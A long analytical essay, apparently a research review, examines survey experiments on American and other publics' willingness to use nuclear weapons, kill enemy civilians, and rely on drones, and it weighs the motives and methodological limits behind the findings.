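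Preble thinks respondents chose the bomb out of vengeance. Sagan and Valentino were more careful, writing that "something other than pure utilitarian assessments" of American and Iranian lives had influenced the choice. That could include a wish to win outright. Someone might reject the deal because Iran could break it, or because letting an aggressor's leader go free would encourage another attack. Retribution and total victory are both reasons to choose the bomb, and the answers to this question don't show which one motivated respondents.

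Some respondents gave reasons that suggest a desire for retribution. One justified the strike by claiming that Iranians had been "dancing in the streets" after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Another wrote "Kill the cockroaches." According to Stanford News, a large majority of those who favored nuclear use said the Iranian people bore some responsibility for the attack because they had not overthrown their government. Support was also higher among people who approved of the death penalty for murder.

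These findings are correlational, though, and respondents may have blamed the civilians after agreeing to kill 100,000 of them. Sagan himself has suggested that blaming foreign civilians in retrospect helps people rationalize their deaths.

Another of the 2014 experiments avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the victims' guilt at random. A small air strike on a Taliban chemical weapons facility had a 45% chance of success and would kill 20 villagers, while a large one had a 90% chance and would kill 500. Respondents were significantly more likely to choose the large strike if they read that the villagers supported the Taliban than if they read that the villagers opposed it. The chance of success and the number of deaths were the same in both versions, so respondents must have given less weight to the lives of villagers who sympathized with the enemy, even though those villagers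 had not attacked anyone.

In another version, the large strike would deliberately hit civilian homes to "send a strong signal" to other villages. Nearly two in three respondents chose it, no fewer than when the deaths were a side effect. OpenGlobalRights presents this as a rejection of the rule against targeting civilians. But this version also gave the strike an extra military benefit, the warning to other villages, which may have offset some of the respondents' moral discomfort.

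The 2014 survey also tested how the wish to win affects support for killing civilians. Respondents could attack a meeting of Taliban leaders with a small strike that would kill 20 civilians or a large one that would kill 200 and was twice as likely to work. Support for the large strike fell by over 20% when the leaders were low-ranking and killing them would have little effect on the war. So people take military value into account, as just war theory, the traditional doctrine on the ethics of war, says they should. But even in that case, 44% chose the large strike, accepting 180 extra civilian deaths for little military benefit.

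The motives also reinforce one another. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* scored respondents on eight questions meant to measure punitiveness, including whether they supported the death penalty, believed in hell and agreed that "some people deserve to suffer". Those who gave at least five punitive answers were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who gave one or none. Even in the most punitive group, no more than 20% supported a strike when the story mentioned no American deaths, but over 40% did when it mentioned 100.

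One hundred lives can hardly justify that jump if the lives of 100,000 Iranians also count. Neither force protection nor vengeance alone explains it. The deaths of their own soldiers seem to give punitive people an occasion to punish, though this comparison is a little less secure because the group that read of no deaths was surveyed later.

Few respondents wanted as many Iranians dead as possible. When everyone could later choose between the two strikes and the ground war, only 4% to 5% picked the strike that would kill 2 million. Both strikes would save the same soldiers, so the only reason to pick the larger one was the additional 1.9 million deaths, or whatever a respondent hoped those deaths would achieve. Most people who had been willing to kill 2 million when they weren't offered a smaller strike switched to the smaller one once they could. In 1945, 23% of *Fortune*'s respondents wished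 that the United States had quickly dropped many more atomic bombs. Today, the desire for retribution seems mostly to make people more willing to accept civilian deaths, and much less often to make them want those deaths.

The gap between the parties also depends on punitiveness. Among respondents who first saw the smaller strike, 43.5% of Republicans and 20.6% of Democrats chose it, but among the highly punitive in both parties, about 47% did. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* concludes that the partisan gap is mostly psychological. That is doubtful, because the eight questions also covered gun ownership, abortion, the southern border and Confederate monuments. People who answer all of these similarly have similar politics, whichever party they identify with, so comparing them removes much of the political difference between the parties along with any difference in temperament.

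Women's answers are better evidence for the protective motive. Women are less hawkish than men in most polls about war, but in the 2024 survey they were more likely than men to choose a nuclear strike in all ten versions where it would prevent a stated number of American deaths, from 100 to 40,000. When the story mentioned no deaths, men were more willing. The researchers had predicted this reversal, on the theory that women care more about protecting the troops. It may also help explain why so few women call the bombing of Hiroshima justified in polls that don't mention soldiers. However, women who chose a strike were more likely than men who did so to describe their preference as slight, so their support might be easier to lose.

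### Other publics and other enemies

Some scholars have argued that Americans are unusually hawkish and that other Western publics take the norms against using nuclear weapons and killing civilians more seriously. Dill and colleagues tested this in *Kettles of Hawks* with an experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to violate the norms, the French and Americans were about equally willing, and the British were consistently the least willing.

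In all four countries, a majority or close to it would support using nuclear weapons if they worked better than conventional ones, and support fell as the number of civilian deaths rose. Flat prohibitions on using nuclear weapons or targeting civilians had little effect on opinion in any of the countries. Within the four countries, people were more likely to support a strike if they put compatriots further ahead of foreign civilians or were more retributive. The first trait corresponds to the motive of saving soldiers and the second to punishment, while the response to effectiveness reflects the wish to win. All three motives therefore appear outside the United States, but four Western-aligned democracies, three with nuclear weapons and one widely believed to have them, are a narrow sample of the world.

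Israel ranked highest even though its sample included Arab citizens, who tend to be much more dovish about force and are often left out of Israeli polls. Inkstick points out that including them did not lessen the sample's overall openness to nuclear weapons.

In four experiments that extended this work to India, Schwartz found that Americans and Indians supported nuclear use by an allied or partner country as much as use by their own. Americans were as willing to see Israel attack Iran with a nuclear weapon as to see the United States do it, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What Public Opinion Says About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*. Support was lower when the attacker was neither an ally nor a partner. Respondents seem to have judged nuclear use by whether the attacker was on their side. An objection to nuclear weapons as such should have applied to every attacker equally, and concern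 only for their own country's interests should have made them less supportive of a strike by a friendly country.

Schwartz found between 37% and 54% support even for strikes by foreign countries. Support was high but mostly short of a clear majority, and closer to the 2024 results than to the 56% found in 2015.

The choice of enemy may have inflated some of these figures. In a 2013 Gallup survey, about nine in ten Americans viewed Iran unfavorably, making it the least-liked country on a list that included North Korea. In Sagan and Valentino's scenario, Iran had also attacked first, as Japan did in 1941. Preble suspects that Americans would be less willing to kill on this scale in a war their own government had started, which is plausible given how much blame mattered in the other experiments.

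Schwartz's targets also all lacked nuclear weapons, as a Lawfare article on the experiments points out, so respondents could approve of a strike without having to consider nuclear retaliation. Americans who opposed using gas against Japan in 1944 did face a risk of retaliation, because Germany could still have responded with gas.

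## Does the public hold moral limits that survive military advantage?

Sagan and Valentino called Americans' commitment to noncombatant immunity shallow because most of their respondents would rather bomb an Iranian city than lose 20,000 more soldiers in a ground war. But most respondents could choose only between those two options, and the scenario did not mention that deliberately bombing civilians is a war crime. In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) put a key question from the experiment to new respondents and varied it to test how much these omissions had mattered. They concluded that most Americans would probably oppose such an attack in a real war.

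### New questions about the same war

OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump*, an account of the research, describes a survey of 2,500 Americans through the polling company YouGov. They all read a news story in which the United States could strike an Iranian city, killing 100,000 civilians, or fight on and lose 20,000 soldiers. Carpenter and Montgomery call the strike saturation bombing, so the closest comparison in the 2015 study is the conventional strike, which 67% preferred. The questions differed from group to group:

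- One group had to lean towards "strike" or "continue ground war" on a six-point scale with no midpoint.
- Another group did the same, but first said how strongly they agreed that it is wrong to attack civilians intentionally and directly in war.
- Some respondents first had to say whether such attacks were legal, and some read that the law always forbids them.
- One group saw no list of options and wrote down what they would do as president.

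In the first group, 57% leaned towards the strike, compared with 46% of those who had answered the ethics question first. The 11-point drop is unlikely to be chance if each group had at least about 160 people, which is a safe assumption in a survey of this size. The ethics question gave respondents no new facts or arguments, so the drop must come from people who already had some objection to killing civilians but hadn't applied it.

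The same group's answers are also good evidence against a firm rule. About 80% of respondents agreed that attacking civilians was wrong, yet 46% then chose to do it. Even if the 20% who disagreed or were unsure all preferred the strike, at least 26% of respondents must have called such attacks wrong and then chosen one, which is nearly a third of those who endorsed the principle. People seem to behave similarly with chemical weapons. Allison and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Blair, Chu and Schwartz in which many self-identified believers in the chemical weapons taboo turned out to be "insincere".

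Legal knowledge seems to matter even more than ethics. Of the respondents who knew that targeting civilians is illegal, 45% preferred the strike, compared with 72% of those who got the question wrong. But the researchers couldn't assign this knowledge at random, and some of the 27-point gap may come from people believing the strike is legal because they want it. According to UMass Amherst's *Americans Would Oppose War Crimes in a War with Iran*, respondents in a companion experiment were much more likely to call the bombing of civilians legal if they had considered the Iran scenario first, which suggests that this happens.

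The paper on that experiment, *Breaking Bad?* (Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen 2020), also reports that telling people about earlier survey results can increase support for war crimes. This is a problem for researchers because press coverage, which favors their most alarming findings, could have the same effect.

When respondents could write whatever they liked, only 34% proposed the strike. Nearly half rejected both options and suggested withdrawing, negotiating or bombing only military targets. That leaves at most about a fifth who chose to continue the ground war, compared with 43% in the forced version. Carpenter and Montgomery are right that the forced choice exaggerated support for the strike by hiding people who wanted neither option, but it exaggerated support for the ground war just as much. People who accepted the dilemma as the story presented it still preferred the strike by nearly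 two to one. The open question shows that many Americans would look for a way out, as Sagan and Valentino also found when they offered a peace deal, but it provides little evidence of what those people would do if there were none.

Carpenter also disputes that the public has a strong desire for retribution. In *Americans Oppose Killing Civilians. Reports Saying Otherwise Are Wrong* (Duck of Minerva, 2019), she reports that only 12% of those who would bomb the city gave reasons like "bomb them all", and only 6% did so when the question was open-ended. These figures count only people who volunteered such a reason. The experiment that varied whether Afghan villagers supported the Taliban is better evidence because it could also detect a desire for retribution in people who would never admit to it.

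### Sagan and Valentino's reply

In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino restated their 2015 results and their original conclusion, which covered only wars in which an enemy has provoked the United States and American soldiers' lives are at stake. They had called the level of support "deeply troubling" and proposed that researchers look for interventions to reduce it. Asking people about ethics before they choose is one such intervention, so its success is compatible with their account. A commitment is not deep if a single survey question can strengthen it by 11 points. Both sides emphasized that they wanted to learn how to strengthen such norms.

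Carpenter and Montgomery showed that the forced choice overstates how many Americans want to bomb a city, and that support depends on whether anyone brings up ethics. Their prediction about a real war is less certain. They expect generals, human rights groups and international organizations to invoke the law. These groups surely would, but other people would argue for the strike, and the experiment didn't include their arguments. After the ethics question, a slim majority of 54% opposed the strike, but they were stating a preference, and some of them might still have approved of a president who ordered the bombing.

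Sagan and Valentino's phrase "easily overcome" seems too strong, since more than four in ten people kept their objection when 20,000 soldiers' lives were at stake, even without a reminder about ethics. In a Belfer Center seminar titled *Good News, Bad News*, Carpenter presented findings that these norms are "both stronger and more fragile than scholars believe". That is closer to Sagan and Valentino's view than the tone of the debate suggests.

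The two sides also disagreed about a 2019 survey on North Korea. Sagan's team asked Americans about a preventive strike, with expected civilian deaths ranging from 15,000 to 1.5 million, and reported "a shocking willingness to support the killing of enemy civilians". Carpenter replied that 77% had opposed killing civilians, whether with conventional or nuclear weapons. They mostly disagree about whether a 23% minority is shocking. A preventive strike comes before any ground war, so it can't end one and bring the soldiers home. Opposition was higher than in the Iran scenario, as would be expected if many people's objections are conditional.

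### Moral reasons for using the bomb

Rathbun and Stein (2020) argue in *Greater Goods* that much of this debate is wrong to treat morality as a source of restraint and military advantage as what overcomes it. In their view, scholars have wrongly equated concern for consequences with national selfishness, and moral obligation with refusing to use weapons of mass destruction. For example, one person might oppose a nuclear strike only because other countries could copy it and attack America, while another might support it out of a sense of duty to the soldiers. A researcher who equates morality with refusal would misclassify both, because the first is acting from self-interest and the second from moral conviction.

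Rathbun and Stein draw on moral psychology, which distinguishes concern for individuals' welfare from "binding" values, such as loyalty and respect for authority, that hold a group together. In their data, Americans with stronger binding values were more willing to use nuclear weapons against terrorists. *Just business?* re-analyzed the data and found that moral condemnation strongly mediated this link. People with stronger binding values tended to condemn more strongly, and those who condemned more strongly were more willing to use nuclear weapons.

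Researchers can't randomly assign people's values, so these findings are correlations. They still help interpret the Iran experiments, because respondents who wanted to punish Iranians may have thought punishment was morally right. An appeal to ethics might not restrain them.

Public support for using force also depends on whether the attacker means to kill civilians. Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon?* describes a dissertation by Roblin that used six survey experiments, two on nationally representative samples. Support fell as the deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional. Concern for civilians persisted even when the strike was militarily effective. Roblin attributes this to an automatic revulsion at cruelty towards defenseless people, rather than to respect for the law.

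In the 2014 experiment, by contrast, deliberately hitting Afghan homes to warn other villages did not reduce support for a strike. Perhaps people dislike intentional killing but tolerate it when the deaths themselves serve a purpose. Testing this would require an experiment that varies intent and purpose separately.

### When people picture the consequences

People who barely notice the difference between 100,000 deaths and 2 million may not have pictured either. Koch and Wells tested whether vivid information about the consequences of a nuclear attack would change minds in a representative sample of Americans. According to Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022), the information reduced support for using nuclear weapons, on both moral and self-interested grounds. Explicitly mentioning the risk of nuclear retaliation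 also reduced support.

Some of the support in other experiments therefore probably depends on respondents not thinking about what the weapon does. But a vivid account of young soldiers dying in a ground war might make people more willing to bomb, and a government that wanted to use nuclear weapons would make sure the public heard it.

### Does the weapon matter apart from the deaths?

People might reject nuclear weapons only because they expect them to kill more people, and have no separate objection to the weapon itself. The 2023 conjoint experiment by Allison and colleagues covered American strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. It varied the weapon and the number of deaths independently, so it can separate their effects. Respondents first read a short description of each weapon. The table gives the results in points on the five-point approval scale.

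| Weapon | Approval compared with a conventional strike | Gain when the chance of success rises from 65% to 95% | Loss when deaths rise from "some" to "a massive amount" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | +0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Conventional | 0 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Cluster munitions | −0.24 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Chemical | −0.73 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Biological | −0.76 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Nuclear | −0.91 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

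Allison and colleagues describe this as a clear hierarchy, with cyber attacks at the top and nuclear weapons at the bottom, but some of the differences between ranks are too small to rely on. Cyber attacks' lead over conventional strikes has a margin of error of about 0.07, so the two are tied on this scale. Chemical and biological weapons are also practically level.

Respondents distinguished most sharply between weapons of mass destruction and other weapons. Allison and colleagues measure the differences in approval with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the answers. Values around 0.5 count as medium and those around 0.8 as large. Replacing a weapon of mass destruction with a weapon outside that group generally changed approval by more than 0.5, although the gap with cluster munitions was closer to 0.4. Approval differed by only 0.14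 between nuclear and chemical weapons and 0.12 between nuclear and biological weapons. More than two-thirds of respondents strongly supported a ban on all three, while less than a third strongly supported banning cluster munitions.

Deaths also mattered a great deal. Respondents approved of 31.5% of the strikes that would kill "some" people, 21.4% of those that would kill "many" and 16.3% of those that would kill "a massive amount". Raising the chance of success increased approval only from 19.8% to 26.5%. Respondents were 23.1 points more likely to choose a strike with few deaths and a 65% chance of success than one with massive deaths and a 95% chance. The descriptions referred to "people" rather than civilians, so the experiment was not a pure test of noncombatant immunity.

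The type of weapon could nevertheless matter more than deaths and success combined. By the study's estimates, a conventional strike with a 65% chance of success and "a massive amount" of deaths would get an average rating of about 2.2 out of 5, while a nuclear strike with a 95% chance of success and only "some" deaths would get just under 2.0. Anyone who cared only about deaths and success would prefer the nuclear strike, unless they doubted that it would kill so few people.

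Success also counted for less when people disliked the weapon. Raising the odds of success from 65% to 95% added 0.27 points for a conventional strike, but about half as much for a nuclear strike and a third as much for a biological one. Allison and colleagues think people's objections to these weapons partly cancel the benefit of a successful strike. The evidence for this is modest, since the nuclear difference is barely statistically significant and the differences for chemical weapons and cluster munitions are not significant.

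Respondents in the 2023 study chose a non-nuclear strike 76% of the time when it had a 65% chance of success and the nuclear alternative had a 95% chance. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* points out that the non-nuclear strike was seven times as likely to fail (35% compared with 5%). In *Atomic Aversion*, only about half rejected the nuclear strike when it was twice as likely to work, but that experiment had a larger gap in effectiveness, and its target was a terrorist group's nuclear bomb. In the 2023 study, the target was a factory, so respondents had less to lose if the strike failed, and their opponents could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The scenario also didn't describe American soldiers whom the strike would save. The experiment therefore shows that the aversion to nuclear weapons survives a better chance of success, but not that it survives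 the prospect of saving American soldiers, which moved people most in the Iran scenario.

Fear of retaliation might explain part of the ranking. Allison and colleagues think it matters less than norms, because respondents expected a significant Chinese counterattack about as often after a conventional strike (87.1%) as after a chemical one (87.6%). Respondents also expected one slightly more often after a biological strike than after a nuclear strike, yet disliked nuclear weapons more. But the researchers didn't ask how bad the counterattack would be. A respondent could think China equally likely to retaliate in every case and still fear nuclear retaliation far more. Koch and Wells's results suggest that such fears reduce support.

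The order at the bottom of the table may also depend on the scenario. Smetana and colleagues (2023) found that Americans preferred nuclear to chemical weapons, perhaps because they associate chemical weapons with "rogue" states. Americans in 1945 also favored the atomic bombings far more than the use of poison gas, although the war ended between the two polls, which may explain part of the difference.

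Allison and colleagues did not include autonomous weapons and recommend that future research do so. If people judge weapons largely by category, they might object to an autonomous weapon even when it kills no more people than a conventional one. But they might also treat it as another conventional weapon, so we can't infer from the 2023 results where it would rank.

### A rule for some people and a price for others

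Military advantage changes too many answers for all Americans to be following an absolute rule against nuclear weapons or attacks on civilians. But the results also suggest that people differ widely in how much advantage it would take to overcome their objections. In the 2024 Iran survey, increasing the number of American lives at stake from 100 to 40,000 raised support for the smaller nuclear strike only from about a fifth to a half. Psychic numbing could explain some of this weak response, but it can't easily explain why so many people chose the strike to save 100 soldiers while so many others refused it to save 40,000.

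The results fit a divided public better than a uniform one. Some people accept a nuclear strike for very little, some only to save many soldiers, and some not at all. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* concludes that there is "no general human approach to nuclear weapons in war". The 2024 survey implied that at most half of its respondents were absolutists. Carpenter and Montgomery's survey implies a similar upper limit, since 54% resisted the conventional strike after the ethics question.

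The 2023 conjoint data could help show how many people hold an absolute rule against nuclear strikes. Each respondent rated about three nuclear strikes on average. Someone with an absolute rule should have given every one the lowest rating, however few people it would kill and however likely it was to work. A large group of such respondents would explain why deaths and success both had weaker effects on ratings of nuclear strikes. But averages can't distinguish this group from people who all reacted a little less strongly, so it would be more informative to count the respondents who gave every nuclear strike the lowest rating.

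If the mixture is roughly right, the people in the middle determine the majority. In the Iran scenario, there were enough of them that asking about ethics turned a 57% majority for bombing the city into a 54% majority against it.

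## Does replacing soldiers with machines make the public readier to use force?

In the imagined wars with Iran, Americans were much more willing to bomb a city when doing so would save more American soldiers. A country that fights with machines doesn't face that choice, because few of its soldiers are in danger. Critics of armed drones, which a crew can fly from thousands of miles away, worry that removing this danger will make war too easy to start. Peter Singer, who writes about military technology, argues that politicians take war less seriously when voters' sons and daughters no longer die in it. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, tested such fears in a series of survey experiments on Americans.

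### Why support falls when soldiers die

Casualty sensitivity is the degree to which support for a war or operation falls as a country's own soldiers die. The political scientist John Mueller compared American polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars with the casualty counts and found that support fell with the logarithm of total casualties. In a passage quoted on a blog by Miller (2007), Mueller says support dropped by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties grew tenfold, so a rise from 100 to 1,000 lowered support as much as a rise from 10,000 to 100,000. By that estimate, each doubling of casualties lowered support by about 4.5 points (15 × log₁₀ 2).

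Mueller explains in a passage reprinted in *Mueller on Iraq* that early losses reduce public support the most because reluctant supporters leave quickly, and that the decline slows once only more committed supporters remain. Gartner and Segura reexamined Mueller's data in *War, casualties, and public opinion* and found that recent casualties, as well as the running total, affected support when losses were accelerating.

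Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler, three other political scientists, argue that people will tolerate many deaths in a war they think is right and expect to win. In their experiments on an imagined intervention in Yemen, moderately good prospects of success were enough to sustain support, and casualties didn't reduce it until they were fairly high. In eight waves of surveys about Iraq, fewer than 5% of respondents said they measured progress by American casualties. This suggests that the two accounts are different, because most people don't define success as few American deaths.

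Sidman and Norpoth (2012) found that the prospect of victory also mattered in Korea and Vietnam, the two wars behind Mueller's curve. The evidence from Iraq is more disputed. *Casualties and Polls*, a published exchange about the three researchers' work, includes the objection that they divided the war's casualties into artificial phases. The political scientist Adam Berinsky argues that partisanship heavily influences whether people expect to win, so some may expect victory because they already support the war.

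If Mueller is right, a war fought by machines should keep its reluctant supporters for years. His formula implies that holding casualties at 100 instead of 10,000 would preserve 30 points of support, but it has no value at zero casualties, so we can't use it to estimate support for a war without any. If Gelpi and his colleagues are right, those who consider the war wrong or hopeless would still oppose it, so the gain should be smaller unless people also think machines are more likely to win.

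The two accounts are partly compatible. Mueller (2000) attributes the high initial support for the Korean and Vietnam wars largely to the public seeing both as necessary, or at least acceptable. His curve describes how a war loses support after it begins, while most drone experiments measure support for launching an attack, so they test his theory only indirectly.

### A simple model of substitution

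Suppose that someone accepts a strike whenever

benefit × chance of success > (weight of own deaths × own deaths) + (weight of foreign deaths × foreign deaths).

Suppose a person would sacrifice up to 100 of their own country's soldiers for a strike certain to succeed, and gives each foreign death a tenth of the weight of a soldier's death. If the strike would kill 40 of those soldiers and 100 foreigners, the weighted death toll is 40 + 10 = 50, so the person would support it only if its chance of success were above 50%. If machines replace the soldiers, the weighted toll falls to 10, and a chance just above 10% is enough.

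| Who carries out the strike | Benefit | Own deaths | Foreign deaths | Weight of a foreign death | Chance of success must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 100 | 40 | 100 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Machines | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Soldiers, for a more important goal | 400 | 40 | 100 | 0.1 | 12.5% |
| Machines, for a more important goal | 400 | 0 | 100 | 0.1 | 2.5% |
| Machines, when foreign lives count for more | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.4 | 40% |

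In this model, machines make less difference when the goal is important, lowering the required chance by 10 points instead of 40. Crewed aircraft that the enemy can't shoot down should be almost as acceptable as drones. Most of the effect would disappear if people gave foreign lives more weight once their own soldiers were safe.

A drop from 50% to 10% changes this person's answer only if the strike's chance of success lies between the two. Someone who thinks the strike is 90% likely to work would accept it either way. So a drop this large could have only a small effect on public support, even if everyone reasoned like this.

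### Drones, planes and paratroopers

In one of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults read that al-Qaeda had set up training camps in Yemen and that the United States planned to attack them with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, depending on the version. No American personnel would be at risk in the drone version, and in the aircraft version the militants were thought to have no weapons that could hit the planes.

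An attack by paratroopers got a little less support than one by drones. After adjusting for party, age and other traits, Walsh and Schulzke found that the odds of giving the attack the fullest support were 0.72 times as high for paratroopers as for drones. If half of those who read about drones had given the fullest support, about 42% of those who read about paratroopers would have done so. The effect was slightly larger among 1,202 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Crewed aircraft got about as much support as drones in both samples, as the model predicts.

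Respondents expected fewer American casualties from drones than from paratroopers, but about the same chance of success and the same risk to civilians. This suggests that they preferred drones because drones protect soldiers. However, the story they read included this information, so their estimates may only repeat what they had read.

A conjoint experiment, also on 1,000 American adults, avoided this problem by not mentioning American casualties. Respondents played the secretary of defense and chose between pairs of attacks. They again preferred drones to ground troops and did not clearly prefer them to crewed aircraft. A high risk of civilian casualties or a better chance of success changed their choices more than the switch from troops to drones did, which is closer to what Gelpi and his colleagues would expect. But respondents had to pick one attack from each pair, so the experiment could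 not test whether drones made them readier to attack at all.

Opinion polls sometimes show a wider gap in support between drones and crewed planes. In a CBS and New York Times survey released in June 2014, 56% of Americans favored drone strikes against the Islamic State and 43% favored strikes by crewed aircraft. The Yemen story's assurance about the planes may have narrowed the gap there, but it can't explain the conjoint result, because the conjoint descriptions included no such assurance.

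### When the goal matters less

Walsh and Schulzke also varied the purpose of an attack in Yemen: killing terrorists who planned to bomb American airliners, stopping Yemen from firing on oil tankers, protecting a friendly government from rebels, or stopping the army from massacring minorities. For the last three goals, using ground troops instead of drones lowered the estimated probability of support for the attack by 15 to 20 percentage points. The drop was about half as large for counterterrorism, which respondents considered the most important goal.

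The pattern in the table gives some support to the fear that drones make optional wars easier to start. The journalist Zack Beauchamp and the philosopher Julian Savulescu see this as an advantage, because states might then be more willing to stop atrocities abroad. But humanitarian intervention remained unpopular even with drones. A counterterrorism attack by ground troops got more support than a drone strike for any other purpose, so the goal mattered more than the weapon.

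All of these attacks were small. When asked how many American casualties they expected, respondents could choose no range higher than 11 to 100. In the 2015 Iran scenario, 20,000 American lives were at stake. We therefore can't infer from the modest effect of replacing a few paratroopers how people would react to machines that could replace a whole army. The drones of the time couldn't do that, because a state with modern air defenses could easily shoot them down.

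### Do drones create a moral hazard?

A moral hazard exists when people take greater risks because someone else will bear the consequences. John Kaag and Sarah Kreps argue that drones create one by allowing a public to start dubious wars whose victims are all foreign.

To test this, Walsh and Schulzke described a plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge against militants. Some respondents read that alternatives to an American attack, such as airlifting in more Iraqi troops, were likely to work. Others read that they were unlikely to work. The researchers reasoned that if drones created a moral hazard, people who read about drones wouldn't care whether there was a good alternative. But good alternatives reduced support for an attack by roughly 10 to 20 points, whether it involved drones, planes or ground troops. They concluded that the fear of moral hazard is overstated.

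Their test could detect only an extreme form of moral hazard, in which people stop caring about alternatives to force. Suppose the model also includes a peaceful option that costs no lives and has a 30% chance of achieving the same benefit. The strike now has to beat an alternative worth 30, so its chance of success must exceed 80% with soldiers and 40% with machines. The alternative raises both thresholds by 30 points, much as in the experiment, but the threshold for machines is still 40 points lower, so a strike with a 60% chance of success would go ahead with machines but not with soldiers. People can care about alternatives and still accept worse odds when their own side is safe. The bridge experiment shows that Americans had not stopped caring about alternatives, while the Yemen experiments suggest that drones make them somewhat readier to attack.

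### Foreign civilians

Critics also fear that if no soldiers are at risk, the public will stop paying attention to the war and to the civilians it kills. Walsh and Schulzke instead expected people to be more upset when a drone kills civilians than when an ordinary bomb does, because governments promote drones as precise.

In a survey experiment in the summer of 2013, Americans read about a planned attack on insurgent hideouts in Pakistan. One group read about drones and another about equally precise crewed aircraft, and both learned that only 3% of those killed in similar attacks had been civilians. Two more groups read about less precise bombing, for which the figure was 35% or 50%. Everyone then learned that the attack had killed the insurgents and some civilians.

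Before the attack, respondents supported the precise drone strike more than the less precise bombing, by at least 0.65 points on a four-point scale. After they read about civilian deaths, satisfaction fell by 0.63 points on a five-point scale among those who had read about drones and by 0.59 among those who had read about precise crewed aircraft, but hardly changed in the other two groups. The disappointment therefore came from the promise of precision rather than the absence of a pilot. These figures measure changes in satisfaction, so they don't show that people who were promised precision ended up more critical than those who had expected many civilian deaths from the start.

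Respondents wanted to give the victims' families more money after a drone strike (about $30,000 on average) than after an equally precise strike by crewed aircraft (just under $27,000). Walsh and Schulzke infer that even a remote risk to Americans makes people less concerned about foreign victims. That would fit the last row of the table, but the evidence is thin because the two groups did not differ in their support for the attack, their surprise at the deaths or their wish to apologize.

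Another experiment described drone strikes on insurgents in Yemen. Support fell when the attackers could not be sure that everyone they killed would be a fighter. This uncertainty affected support considerably more than whether the insurgents had targeted the United States or only planned attacks in Yemen. Telling respondents that the strikes would violate international law reduced support further, but saying that they might had no consistent effect. Americans still cared about civilians when their own soldiers were safe, but every version involved drones, so we can't tell whether they would have cared less with soldiers in danger.

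Support may also depend on what people know about the targets. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko 2025) summarizes earlier experiments in which Lushenko and his co-authors varied the skin color, location, gender role and sex of the people an American drone would strike. Support was highest among respondents who read none of these details, which suggests that people find it easier to approve of killing someone they know nothing about.

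### What makes a drone strike legitimate

Some scholars hold that killing in war is honorable only if the attackers risk their own lives. According to Walsh and Schulzke, the US Air Force once had a cultural bias against remote attacks because its sense of honor depended on being physically present in battle. Competition with the CIA for money and missions helped overcome that bias.

*The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* reports a March 2021 survey experiment on what makes drone strikes seem legitimate to the public. It varied whether a country used drones tactically, such as to defend its ground forces in a declared war zone, or strategically, such as to kill terrorist leaders elsewhere. It also varied whether the country set its own limits to protect civilians or accepted limits from other countries. No single concern, whether courage, soldiers' safety or the protection of civilians,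 explained people's judgments. People saw strikes as more legitimate when the country's use of drones appeared to be under outside control.

The public could absolve a country of moral blame for civilian deaths from tactical strikes under multilateral limits. Oversight is supposed to protect civilians, so it's troubling if it also makes people more forgiving when civilians die. But people's reactions probably depend on who does the overseeing. In Walsh and Schulzke's conjoint experiment, Republicans were less likely to choose an attack backed by the United Nations Security Council than one backed by America's NATO allies.

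### Would a cheap war keep its support?

People who accept a war because their side would lose no soldiers may stop supporting it if soldiers have to die. In the model, someone who thinks a strike has a 30% chance of success will accept it if machines carry it out but reject it if 40 soldiers would have to die. Many of Mueller's reluctant supporters could therefore back a war that begins with drones, then quickly withdraw their support if it later needed troops.

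Deaths can also make a public more determined. William Boettcher and Michael Cobb argue that support for the Iraq war held up partly because Americans wanted to make sure their soldiers had not died in vain. James Burk found that Americans became more willing to fight in Lebanon after the bombing of the Marine barracks there. Machines don't inspire this kind of loyalty. The American pilot Scott O'Grady drew major media coverage when he was shot down over Bosnia in 1995 and evaded capture for six days. A Predator drone shot down there that August attracted far less attention.

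Wars with few casualties may also make the public less willing to accept casualties in the next one. Harvey Sapolsky and Jeremy Shapiro describe a ratchet in which each such war leads the public to expect even fewer casualties the next time. If the weight of a death on the country's own side rose from 1 to 2 in the model, the original strike with soldiers would need a 90% chance of success instead of 50%.

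Walsh and Schulzke asked only about starting or expanding a conflict, so their experiments can't show whether support for a drone war would last. The American record suggests that a drone war may not need very strong support to continue. The United States began drone strikes in Pakistan in 2004 and carried out about 420 over more than a decade, under presidents of both parties and with little criticism from Congress. But the militants there couldn't reach the people flying the drones, and an enemy that could kill Americans in return would test public support much more severely.

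## Does support for autonomous weapons rise when they protect soldiers or when enemies have them?

The drones in Walsh and Schulzke's experiments kept American crews out of danger, but the crews still chose what to hit. An autonomous weapon would choose its own targets. This could appeal to armed forces because a computer can react faster than a pilot, needs fewer staff, and can keep working when the enemy jams its radio link. Campaigners for a ban reply that the public already rejects such weapons.

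Public opinion on autonomous weapons matters legally as well as politically. The Martens Clause, an old provision in the laws of war, uses the "dictates of public conscience" to protect people from methods of warfare that no treaty covers. In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch cited it in arguing for a ban on autonomous weapons. On that view, widespread revulsion could help make a weapon unlawful, so both sides of the debate began to care about surveys.

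### The first American survey

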